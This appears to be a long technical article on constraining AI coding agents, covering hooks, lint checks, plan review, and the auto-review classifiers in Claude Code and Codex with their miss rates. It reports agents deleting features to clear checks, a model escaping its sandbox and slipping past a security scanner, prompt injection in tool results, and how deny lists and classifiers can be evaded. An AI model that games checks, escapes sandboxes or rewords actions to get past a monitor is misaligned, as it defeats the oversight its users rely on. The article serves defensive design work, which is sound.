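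A hook that runs after a tool call can't undo that call. In one of Anthropic's examples, a script lints each file after the agent writes or edits it. The script's error message goes back to the model, but the edit stays on disk. Another kind of hook runs when the agent is about to finish and can make it keep working, for instance if a test fails.

A hook meant to protect shared branches from deletion has to run before the delete command. A code quality check that runs after every edit can run too early. If the agent renames a function that four other files use, a type checker will report errors in those files until the agent updates them. Running the type checker at the end of the turn avoids these temporary errors, but by then the agent may have built more code on a real mistake.

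Hooks can also fail. According to the unofficial *Hook Stdout Schema Reference*, Claude Code doesn't block the action if the hook's script crashes. A hook that searches a command's text can also miss other commands that have the same effect, just as a deny rule can. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* adds that hooks run with the user's permissions, so a hook from someone else's repository deserves as much caution as any other script. A company can impose hooks that individual users can't switch off, and can block all others.

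### One rule in three forms

Many web applications have a rule that request handlers must not import the database layer. A request handler is the code that answers requests from a browser or app, and the database layer reads and writes stored data. A service layer sits between them and can check whether a customer may see an order before fetching it. A handler that calls the database layer directly may skip that check.

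A rules file can simply state that request handlers must not import the database layer. A lint error for the same rule might read: "Line 4: request handlers must not import the database layer. Call a function in services/, or add one there." A path limit would instead ban writing to the folder that contains the handlers.

| | Sentence in a rules file | Lint error with a repair message | Write-protected handler folder |
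|---|---|---|---|
| **What the agent can still do** | Write the import and finish the task | Write the import, but not finish if a hook requires a clean result | Change anything outside the folder |
| **What a violation costs** | A reviewer's time, or a possible data leak if nobody notices | Usually another round of editing | A failed edit, but legitimate edits to handlers fail too |
| **Who maintains it** | Whoever edits the rules file | Whoever owns the lint rule and updates it when folders move | Whoever opens and closes the folder for each task |

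A protected path enforces this rule poorly, because file permissions control where an agent can write, not what its new code imports. Write-protecting the handler folder would stop the agent from adding a forbidden import there, but it would also stop it from correcting a typo. Write-protecting the database folder instead wouldn't help, because importing a file only requires reading it.

A path limit works better when the task has a natural boundary. An agent that only needs to change the service layer has no reason to write to the handlers. AlteredCraft's *Hook Events*, a workshop handout, includes an example hook that blocks edits to listed files. The limit also has to cover the shell, where many of the harness failures in Zhong and colleagues' collection occurred. The lint rule's configuration is also worth write-protecting, since the agent could otherwise clear the error by changing the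 rule.

A team can also write the rule as a structural test. The test reads the import statements in every file, maps which parts of the program depend on which, and fails if a handler reaches the database without going through the service layer. This can catch a handler that reaches the database through a helper file, which a lint rule for direct imports would miss.

Some teams write rules for agents that a linter could enforce. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) confirmed 58 cases of rules files repeating conventions that tools normally enforce, such as indentation and line length. Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, found that most non-compliance came from instructions that agents almost never followed. A team could check its own records for instructions like these and turn them into automatic checks first.

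### How well agents respond to checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses a model to read the rules file and write a small program to check each rule it can test. Some programs intercept forbidden commands, some search the code for forbidden patterns, and others inspect the map of imports. For rules that require judgement, a model reviews the change but can only issue a warning.

Sharma ran an agent on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, with up to five rounds of feedback. Compliance, the share of final patches with no violations, rose from 67.0% to 88.3% with the checks on. All the remaining violations involved patterns in the code, not commands or architecture. The agent also fixed slightly more of the bugs, 57.3% compared with 53.0%, but the average task took about seven minutes instead of five and a half.

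The same programs gave the agent its feedback and scored the patches, so this result mainly shows that agents fix what a check reports. It is weaker evidence about whether the checks captured what the developers meant. Human reviewers examined 384 violations that the checks had flagged in existing code and found that about 17% were false alarms.

Sharma also tried feedback from a second model that reviewed each patch against the rules file. Only 151 of those 300 patches (50.3%) were clean, fewer than with no feedback. But the paper reports the same count, and the same average of 1.01 violations, whether the automatic checks or the reviewing model judged the patches. This may be a copying error, so the comparison with model feedback is less reliable than the one with written rules alone.

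*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 preferences taken from users' corrections to coding agents. Across six models, agents satisfied 31.6% of the preferences when nobody told them the rules and 54.0% when the relevant rules were in the prompt. With explicit conditions for each rule and checks during the run, they satisfied 70.1%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the clearer conditions.

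*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested rules that were harder to infer from the code. Wynter planted 31 faults in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. One was the reverse of the handler example, a data module that imported a web route. Wynter then asked Claude Code to repair the faults, with and without findings from a commercial checker. Each finding gave the fault's location and the goal of the repair. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept the change's new feature.

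With the findings, the repair rate rose from 26% to 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet 5.5 and from 45% to 93% for Fable 5.1. Sonnet with the findings repaired twice as many runs as the larger Fable did without them, and it cost 17 cents per change instead of 91.

The checker helped mostly by revealing the rule to the agent. When a fault was visible from the code alone, agents without the checker repaired it in nearly every run. The study doesn't compare a check with a clear written rule, because the unaided agents usually had to work out the rules. Wynter's company sells the checker, which detected all 31 faults. Nine free analysis tools with their standard settings detected eight between them, so a team using free tools would have to write many of its own rules.

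The checker's findings may also have helped agents recognise when to stop. Wynter included five changes with no planted fault. Agents without the checker altered the code in 64% to 100% of those runs, depending on the model. Agents with the checker, which reported nothing to fix, never altered it. But the instructions also differed, because Wynter asked agents without the checker to review the change and fix any problems, and the others to fix only what the checker reported.

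### OpenAI's harness engineering

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that used such checks to build a product with Codex without writing any code by hand. In five months, the repository grew to about a million lines through roughly 1,500 merged changes. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven.

The team began with one large AGENTS.md file. It took up space that the model needed for the task and the code, went out of date, and was hard to verify. The team replaced it with about 100 lines that point to more detailed documents. Automatic checks test whether those documents are current and correctly linked.

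They also turned rules about the program's structure into code. Each part of the business has a fixed order of layers, from data types to the user interface, and code can depend on other layers in only one direction. Custom linters and structural tests, which Codex wrote, enforce this order. The engineers put repair instructions in the linters' error messages, so the agent sees how to fix a violation when a check fails. When a review comment or a bug exposes a recurring problem, they update the documentation, and if that isn't enough, they turn the rule into a check.

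The team leaves other choices to the agent. For instance, Codex must check the format of data that enters the system, but it can choose how. The team also lets changes merge with few blocking checks, because its agents work so quickly that fixing a mistake takes less time than waiting. Lopopolo says that merging this way would be irresponsible for a team that produced code more slowly. The approach also depends on mistakes being easy to reverse.

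These checks alone didn't keep the code clean. The engineers spent every Friday tidying up poor code until they added more rules and had Codex regularly search for violations and propose fixes.

The account has no comparison group, so it can't show how much the linters contributed. The claim that the product took about a tenth of the usual time is the team's own estimate, and OpenAI sells the agent. Lopopolo cautions that the results depend on this repository's tools and that the team doesn't yet know how the structure will hold up over years.

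### A reviewer and 11 planted faults

Strict coding rules may also make an agent's work easier to review. Winninger (2026) tested this in *Steerability via constraints*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Winninger argues for controlling agents with the same access limits and enforced conventions that companies use for human engineers. The experiment measures how well a second model finds faults, so it doesn't show whether the rules change what a coding agent writes.

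Winninger made two versions of a Python program of about 500 lines. The strict version had precise types, data that couldn't be changed once created, and invariants (conditions that must always hold) written beside the code they governed. The looser version had simpler types and kept its invariants in a separate architecture file. Winninger then designed 11 backdoors (deliberately hidden faults), which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote into the code. The program still passed its ordinary tests.

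The reviewer was Gemma 4 e4b, a small open model. It examined one function at a time in several passes, each with a different question. In half the conditions, it also received a documentation tool's summary of the surrounding module and the types the function used.

| | Without the documentation tool | With the documentation tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Looser code** | 6 of 11 faults found (54.5%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
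| **Strict code** | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 11 (90.9%) |

The rise from 54.5% to 90.9% therefore comes from two changes, and with either one alone the reviewer found nine faults. The three extra faults that the reviewer found in the strict code without the tool all broke an invariant. In one, a function worked only if its input was already sorted, although according to the text above it the input could be in any order. Much of the gain may therefore come from putting the invariants next to the code.

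The paper is also inconsistent about what the reviewer saw in the 54.5% condition. One part of the appendix lists the function, the README and the architecture file, while another lists only the function. If the second list is correct, the reviewer didn't see the invariants in that condition.

Strict code also led to more false alarms. Without the tool, about one in nine of the reviewer's findings in the strict code was wrong, compared with none in the looser code. In an earlier version with eight faults and a single review pass, the result was the opposite. The reviewer found five faults in the looser code without the tool and four in the strict code with it. Winninger calls the experiment preliminary, and a difference of four faults in one small program is weak evidence of a general effect.

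### Reviewing the plan before work starts

People can steer an agent by reviewing its plan before it changes anything. The agent reads the code, describes what it intends to do and waits for approval. In the branch cleanup described earlier, a plan to delete branches "on the shared server" would have given the user a chance to limit the work to their own machine.

In the Anthropic data described earlier, users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. A plan covers the whole task in ordinary language, while a permission request often shows a single command without its purpose. A plan is also easy to correct, because the agent hasn't written any code yet.

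The 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous actions plan review prevents, because users may also reject a plan that leaves out a feature or uses a design they dislike. Still, research cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) found that experienced developers use plan approval, along with prompts and validation, to control agents. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents should also show users important choices that come up later, since a plan can't anticipate all of them.

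An agent can depart from an approved plan unless the harness enforces it. In *AgentLens* (2026), at least 15 of 32 reviews of how agents followed instructions reported workflow failures, such as skipped steps, edits before approval or missed checkpoints. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) also warns that an agent may execute something other than what a person approved. The projects it studied combined human approval with a blocking check based on lists of files. A harness could likewise block edits to any file not named in the approved plan, although the agent would need a way to request that a file be added.

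### Passing the check but missing its purpose

An agent can clear a forbidden-import error by deleting the feature that needed the import. Wynter counted how often this happened in 125 runs per model and setting, and tested a second check that reported deleted files.

| Model | Runs with the feature removed, working alone | With findings | With findings and the deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Haiku 4.5** | 13 | 19 | 7 |
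| **Sonnet 5.5** | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| **Fable 5.1** | 44 | 17 | 0 |

A test that looked only for the forbidden import would have counted most of these runs as successes. The deletion check prevented most of them but looked only for missing or emptied files. In 21 other runs across the study, agents kept the file and deleted the validation code that the change was supposed to add.

An agent can take the same kind of shortcut with test coverage, the share of the code that tests run. *Guardrails for Agentic Development*, a developer's account, recommends a rule that coverage can never fall. An agent could satisfy this rule with tests that run the code but barely check the result, so the author combines coverage with type checks, linting and broader tests.

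A check that compares the program's behaviour with a known correct result gives the agent fewer chances to take shortcuts. Nadeau (2026), in *Constrain the Agent, Not the User*, used one while building an emulator, a program that imitates an old games console. The agent could compare each new part with an older emulator that already worked, and it completed the sound and graphics chips with little supervision. Few projects have a finished version to compare against, though. On another part of the work, Nadeau only instructed the agent to test its theories against evidence, and the agent skipped the tests in several places.

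An incomplete check can also make an agent less thorough. One of Wynter's faults broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one of them. Haiku fixed just that call in four of five runs. Without the checker, it repaired the whole fault every time.

Checks that are reasonable individually can together leave the agent with no valid solution. Suppose the linter forbids the database import in a handler, a test requires the handler to return a customer's order, and a path limit prevents the agent from adding the missing function to the service layer. No edit can satisfy all three. Conflicting checks at least produce a visible failure, whereas Codex CLI, when given conflicting written rules, chose one reading and reported success. Zhou and colleagues limit the number of revision requests so that the agent can't keep trying forever, and they record any violation that remains.

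Structural rules can also make the main task harder. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which adding more of these rules lowered the share of tests that agents passed by an average of 27 percentage points.

Anything that nobody specifies or checks is left to the agent's habits. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports three trials in which Sonnet 4.6 received a list of features but no guidance on structure. It built every feature, but the overall quality score fell from 8.42 to 5.08, with the largest losses in architecture and compliance with constraints. Wynter's agents had no compiler, and 50 of the 851 repairs that passed an initial inspection didn't compile.

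In *How do you efficiently steer AI coding agents?*, Qodo, which sells code review tools, suggests turning the part of a rule that is clearly true or false into a check and leaving the rest to written guidance and reviewers. For the handler rule, a linter can confirm that the code goes through the service layer, but someone still has to make sure the service function checks whether the customer may see the order.

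## How is an out-of-bounds action detected?

A detector can check a command's text, compare the action against the user's request, monitor the command's effects, or review the session as a whole. Checks on the text or the action can happen before the command runs. Effects appear only once the command is running, and a pattern across a session may take hours to emerge.

### Filters on the command's text

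Deny rules and other text filters take almost no time, give the same result each time for the same command and don't depend on a model's judgement. But they only compare strings, and different commands can have the same effect. Anthropic warns that an ask rule for git pushes matches the start of the command and misses a push written another way.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 public deny lists tested were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. These figures come from a deliberate search for bypasses, so they measure how well the lists hold up against someone trying to get past them. An agent making an honest mistake is more likely to write the command in the usual way, which a list can catch.

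A text filter also can't determine a command's effects. The command `make clean` deletes whatever the project's build file specifies, which could be temporary files in one project and a local database in another. An allow rule can therefore approve more than its author intended, for example when a familiar command has an unexpected argument.

A gate can avoid some of these problems by working out what a command refers to before judging it. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, built one for Linux. It turns a command into a record of the operation, the files it would affect and, where possible, a fingerprint of the program's contents. It follows links to find each file's real location, so a path that only appears to be inside the project doesn't pass.

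Jing ran 65 test scripts with and without the gate. Without it, 25 scripts had an effect the policy forbade, but with it none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. When Jing wrote the same policy as a profile for AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what programs can access, eight of the 25 forbidden effects still occurred. This was partly because permission to write in a folder also allows a program to destroy the folder's contents. Jing wrote both the rules and the tests, so the results don't show how the gate would handle unfamiliar commands.

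The gate also has limits that better rules wouldn't remove. It checks each statement separately, so it can't use the value of a variable set in the previous one. It checks only effects on files, so it can't determine what a network request would do. Even for a single statement that acts on files, it can fail to identify the target. When Jing relaxed a rule that sent every action without a clear target to a person, a recursive delete passed because the gate hadn't extracted its target.

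### Auto mode's three tiers

An action classifier also compares the agent's action with what the user asked for. In one case at Anthropic, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic says the classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. A text filter could have caught the action only if someone had already listed that role as forbidden.

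Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers so that the classifier checks only those that could do real damage. The lowest tier covers reads, searches and anything the user's own permission rules already allow or block. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one permitting every shell command, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. Narrower rules stay in force unless the user chooses to send every shell command for review.

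The middle tier is file edits inside the project folder, which go ahead without review. Anthropic reasons that the user can review them through version control. This helps less with uncommitted work, since git has no earlier copy to compare. Edits to a few protected paths, including Claude Code's own settings, still go to the classifier.

The top tier covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project. The classifier checks these actions in up to two stages. It first gives a single yes-or-no answer, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it finds no problem, the action runs. Otherwise, it receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action runs.

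Most actions pass the quick stage, so few go on to the slower one. The slower stage allows harmless actions that the quick stage would have blocked, but it also allows a few dangerous ones.

### What the classifier isn't shown

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages, the contents of CLAUDE.md and the agent's tool calls, except for simple reads and searches. Claude Code withholds the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls.

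Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the classifier because the agent might argue persuasively for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved it. It also withholds tool results because planted instructions usually appear there. If a file contains instructions to upload the project's secret settings, the agent may obey them, but the classifier never reads the file. It judges only the upload, which the user didn't ask for.

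Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when the inputs included the prose and results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

When results are withheld, the classifier can't trace where a name came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Newer versions of Claude Code therefore block a forced delete of a whole folder if the target's name came only from earlier command output. The agent can try again with the full path written out, so that the classifier can judge it.

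A second detector scans tool results, which the classifier doesn't receive, for signs of prompt injection before the agent reads them. It adds a warning if it finds any. To succeed, an attack has to get past this scan, redirect the agent and then produce an action that the classifier accepts.

The classifier reads CLAUDE.md, so it can enforce a written rule even when the agent ignores it. A line that says never to force-push (overwrite the history on a shared server) guides the agent and also gives the classifier a reason to block the command. The classifier also applies restrictions that the user states in the conversation. If the user says to wait for a review before deploying, that restriction stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent decides that the review has happened. But Anthropic warns that the classifier rereads these restrictions from the conversation at every check,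 so it can lose one when compaction removes the message.

### Block rules and the trust boundary

In March 2026, the classifier had more than 20 default block rules, which Anthropic divides into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
- relying on something the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an outside repository
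- bypassing review or affecting other people's work

Many of these rules depend on what counts as "outside". By default, the classifier trusts the project folder and the remote repositories configured for that folder when the session began, and treats any other destination as external until the user adds it. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

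The default rules have grown since March, and some have become looser. The original rules, which Willison (2026) excerpted in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch because such pushes bypass review. Current versions allow them but check their contents. A team that wants a person to approve these pushes now has to add its own ask rule.

In August 2026, Anthropic described three changes that give the classifier firmer rules or more facts.

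Some of the classifier's block rules are hard denies, which cover actions it should never approve, even at the user's request. By default, these include sending private data outside. The other block rules are soft denies, which a listed exception or an explicit request can override. The classifier reads a hard deny as ordinary prose and has to decide whether an action falls under it, so a hard deny isn't a hard limit in the sense used here. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the harness applies before the classifier runs.

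Claude Code now also runs `git status` before git commands that could discard uncommitted work and tells the classifier whether there is any work to lose. This is an exception to the policy of withholding results, but the harness gathers the information itself, so the agent can't misreport it.

The August post also says that the classifier checks whether the destination of a push or pull request is public, private or trusted. Anthropic's configuration guide describes a weaker check, in which the classifier assumes that a repository is private unless its address, or something else the classifier can read, suggests otherwise. If the agent looks up a repository's visibility, the classifier receives the command but not the result. Developers who work on public code would therefore benefit from saying so in the settings.

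Willison objects to auto mode because any protection based on a model's judgement is non-deterministic, so the same action might get different answers. He would rather run agents in a sandbox with fixed limits. He notes that the default exceptions let an agent install any package already listed in the project's files, even if an attacker has tampered with it. A sandbox could limit what such a package reaches, but it wouldn't by itself identify the package as malicious.

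### Refusals, retries and subagents

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result and continues working. Claude Code instructs it to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. In March, Anthropic said the refusal included a reason. In most sessions that reason is now the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". This gives the agent less help in finding an acceptable alternative, but also in rewording the same action to get it past the classifier.

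After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user goes back to approving actions by hand. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals, so the session limit is needed to catch an agent that spreads out its attempts.

These limits matter because each retry gives the agent another chance to get a dangerous action past the classifier. Suppose each new version of the action had a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others. The agent would have a 14% chance of getting at least one version through in three tries, and a 64% chance in 20. The real increase is probably smaller, since a classifier that blocks one version is likely to block similar ones.

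In March, an unattended session ended when it reached either limit, because no user was there to take over. According to Anthropic, an unattended agent in current versions keeps working after the refusals. A false alarm therefore no longer ends an overnight job, but nothing stops the agent from continuing to try to take a blocked action.

An agent can also hand part of its task to a subagent, a second agent working under its direction. The subagent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so a classifier that looked only at the subagent's session would treat them as authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment before the subagent starts, checks each action while it runs, and reviews its full history when it finishes. If the final review finds a problem, Claude Code attaches a warning to the subagent's results but still passes them on. Anthropic's March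 post already described the check on assignments, but according to the documentation, versions before 2.1.178 didn't perform it.

### Auto-review in Codex

In OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, the agent works inside the sandbox without review, and a second agent judges its requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI separates the two because training rewards the main agent for finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval request as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

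Ten thousand actions from internal use illustrate how the sandbox and the reviewer divide the work. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the reviewer judged the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

The table compares auto mode with Auto-review, as Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describe them. The details for Codex date from May 2026, and OpenAI has since released a new version.

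| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| **What it reviews** | Most shell commands, network requests and actions outside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and tool calls that need approval |
| **The agent's messages to the user** | Withheld | Included |
| **Results of tool calls** | Withheld, with a few exceptions | Included |
| **Looking things up** | The harness supplies some facts, such as git status | The reviewer can run read-only checks, but rarely does |
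| **What the agent learns from a refusal** | Usually a fixed text | The reviewer's reasons |
| **Limit on refusals** | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| **At the limit** | The user approves by hand, but an unattended agent continues | The turn ends |

The two companies made opposite choices about context. OpenAI's reviewer can read the list in which the agent found a job's name, so it could notice that the job belongs to someone else. But it also reads the agent's own explanations and text that an attacker may have planted. Trębacz and colleagues report cases from their own testing in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands. They don't say whether the extra context was responsible.

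The products also differ in how they treat damage inside the project, where most of the harm in Zhong and colleagues' reports occurred. If an agent uses the shell to delete a project file that existed before the session, auto mode sends the command to the classifier, whose default rules forbid irreversibly destroying such files. Codex's sandbox already permits the same deletion, so the reviewer never receives it. Auto mode covers more because it runs its classifier much more often, which delays most shell commands.

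OpenAI lets a user override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy does not allow users to approve that kind of action.

### Detecting effects

File changes, refused system calls and network logs show what a program actually did or tried to do, however the agent worded the command.

File changes are the easiest to check. A program records the state of a folder before and after a command and compares the two, as Qu and colleagues did in their benchmark of overeager actions. The comparison can miss changes involving an object created while the command runs, because the earlier record doesn't contain it. This happened in three of Jing's 117 test runs. A comparison also shows only that a file has changed or disappeared, so someone still has to decide whether that was acceptable. YoloFS holds an agent's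 changes for review for this reason.

When a sandbox refuses a system call, such as an attempt to write to the folder that holds login keys, the user learns of the attempt without being harmed by it. But sandboxes also refuse many harmless requests, such as the Mojo compiler's request for information about the processor's cache. A useful alert therefore has to be based on what the program tried to access, since a count of refusals would mostly measure how badly the sandbox fits the tools.

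Network logs can show actions on other systems, which leave no trace in local files. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser-using agents that checks the browser's requests before they take effect. It checks requests instead of clicks because any change to a website has to reach the site's server as a request. A coding agent's network log often shows less, because a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic, like Claude Code's, can record only which host a program contacted.

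These records might have been little help in detecting the PocketOS deletion. A comparison of local files would have shown no deletion, and a connection to Railway, the company's own host, would not have looked suspicious in a network log.

Any log also has to be kept where the agent can't change it. In Jing's tests without the gate, one script erased the test run's 47-entry log, and another added a forged entry. The file comparison didn't cover the log's folder, so it recorded the erasing script as having no effect. Claude Code's default classifier rules now list changes to the session's transcript as actions to block.

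### Harm spread over many steps

An agent can cause harm through a series of actions that each look reasonable. Suppose it copies a few customer records into a test file to reproduce a bug, commits the test, and later pushes the project to a public repository. Only a detector that connects the push with the copying would catch the leak.

Auto mode can make some of these connections because its classifier reads earlier tool calls as well as the current one. Its original rules, for example, required it to block even read-only actions if the agent was clearly using them to prepare for something forbidden. But the classifier still allows or blocks only one action at a time.

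OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company added a monitor that follows the whole session. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions specified. In another case, it got past a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

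OpenAI withdrew access to the model and built a monitor that checks the session as it runs for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Unlike blocking a single command, pausing the session can stop a plan even when its next step would look harmless. But a pause can't undo earlier steps, such as sending a secret off the machine.

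To test the monitor and its other new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before and that everything they missed was low severity. It gives no numbers, and the model didn't necessarily repeat the same behaviour in the reruns. One of the misses was a command to kill every process the model was able to kill on its machine, which failed only because it timed out.

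A monitor can read the whole session and still misunderstand it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make harmless-looking requests or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning as well. A detector that judges actions and ignores reasoning, such as auto mode's classifier, can still catch a model that conceals its reasoning but does something forbidden.

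### Ownership and consent

A user might accept a command in one situation and reject the same command in another. Deleting the branch `login-fix` is harmless if the agent created it an hour ago, but a serious mistake if a colleague has been working on it all week. The command contains only the branch's name, and any record of who owns the branch is on the server or in someone's memory.

Auto mode uses the session's history as a substitute. Anthropic's default rules let an agent delete jobs it created earlier in the same session, but block it from deleting a database or similar resource it didn't create unless the user named that resource. This works for anything created during the session, but it can't distinguish something the user made yesterday from something a colleague made.

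Claude Code lets a hook pass information to the classifier, so a developer can use one to supply the missing fact. For example, after the agent lists some jobs, a hook could look up who owns each one and pass that on. The hook should pass on only facts it has looked up itself. Anthropic withholds results from the classifier to prevent prompt injection, and copying in text that other people wrote would bring back that risk.

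Consent is harder to check, because it depends on what the user meant. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's permission too broadly. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change) as permission to force-push. In others, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

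The written standard is stricter than the classifier's behaviour in those cases. A request overrides a soft deny only if it directly and specifically describes the action, so "force-push this branch" counts but "clean up the repo" doesn't. For some actions, the user also has to name a later effect. For example, permission to commit a change to a build script isn't enough if the change would send a secret to a new destination when the script next runs.

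A program can check consent mechanically if it has a list of what the user authorised. Jing's gate compares such a list with the files that a command would affect and flags any that aren't on it. The list has to come from somewhere other than the command. In an early round of tests, Jing generated the lists from the commands themselves, so they always matched and the check could never flag a file. A list that the agent writes for itself would have a similar weakness unless the user checks it first.

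Even explicit consent doesn't show that the user owns the target. A user can ask an agent to cancel a particular job they wrongly believe is theirs. The action matches a clear request, so a classifier has good reason to allow it. A cluster that lets people cancel only their own jobs would still block the cancellation.

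## How often do the detectors get it wrong?

In tests Anthropic published in March 2026, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the overeager actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. Independent researchers have since built harder tests and found much higher miss rates. These errors now affect more people because, according to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode by default.

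### Anthropic's results by stage

Auto mode's classifier has a quick first stage that tends to block and a slower second stage that rechecks what the first flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. It also generated 1,000 attempts to send data outside, many of them disguised.

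| | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless actions blocked** (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| **Overeager actions missed** (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| **Data leaks missed** (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage allows about 810 of the 850 harmless calls that the quick stage would have blocked. It also allows about one in nine of the overeager actions that the quick stage caught, and these make up roughly 60% of all misses.

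In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model interpreted the user's consent too broadly, as in the earlier force-push case. An instruction to reason carefully may make the model more likely to find a justification in what the user said, though Anthropic doesn't report how many misses this caused.

The 17% is a rough figure because it corresponds to nine of only 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to any whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. The false-positive rate is much more precise, because it is based on 40 wrong blocks in 10,000 calls, which gives a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

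The 52 overeager actions include only those that someone noticed, and unnoticed ones may also be harder for the classifier to detect. Anthropic also tuned the quick stage on these same actions, so it would probably do worse than 6.6% on new cases.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It considers auto mode a substantial improvement on bypass mode, but arguably a step back for someone who carefully reviews every action. It doesn't recommend replacing careful review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

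OpenAI has published comparable figures for Auto-review, its equivalent for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues ran it on requests to leave the sandbox that users had already approved, and it approved 99.1%. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct refusals, since users approve requests so readily. Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. It missed 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack, but 9.8% when the test also covered categories such as destructive deletion. The researchers say Auto-review rated most of the extra misses too minor to block, and they often agreed with that rating.

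The 9.7% doesn't show that Auto-review is better than auto mode, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. The false-positive rates are also hard to compare. Auto-review refused about 1% of the actions it reviewed, but only 0.07% of all actions, because most ran inside the sandbox without review. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 calls include file reads and other actions that skip the classifier. If they do, the false-positive rate for the calls the classifier reviewed is higher than 0.4%.

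### What these rates mean for one session

Suppose the classifier reviews 400 harmless calls in an afternoon of an agent's work. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, it wrongly blocks 1.6 of them on average, and the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.996⁴⁰⁰, or about 80%. The quick stage alone would wrongly block 34 on average. After a wrong block, the agent usually has to retry once.

If the agent also attempts four dangerous actions, and misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83⁴, or about 53%. Because the miss rate is uncertain, this chance could range from about 31% to 76%.

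Misses probably aren't independent. A classifier that treats a vague request as permission once is likely to do so again an hour later. In the extreme case, it would miss either all four actions or none. The chance of any harm would then fall to 17%, but any session with a miss would let all four actions through. The average is 0.68 misses per session whether or not the misses are independent.

Few sessions are likely to contain four dangerous attempts. Anthropic doesn't report how often its agents attempt dangerous actions, although that frequency matters as much as the miss rate. If one in 1,000 reviewed calls were dangerous, a dangerous action would get through in about one of every 15 sessions of 400 calls.

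On that assumption, most blocks would be mistakes. Out of 10,000 calls, ten would be dangerous, and the classifier would stop about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones. A user who checked the blocked actions would find that five out of six were false alarms, and might start overriding blocks out of habit.

Under the same assumption, the slower stage would prevent about 810 wrong blocks for each extra dangerous action it let through. If each wrong block wastes half a minute, that saves nearly seven hours. The saving is worth it if the extra dangerous action is a force-push that a colleague can repair in an hour, but not if it is the deletion of a production database.

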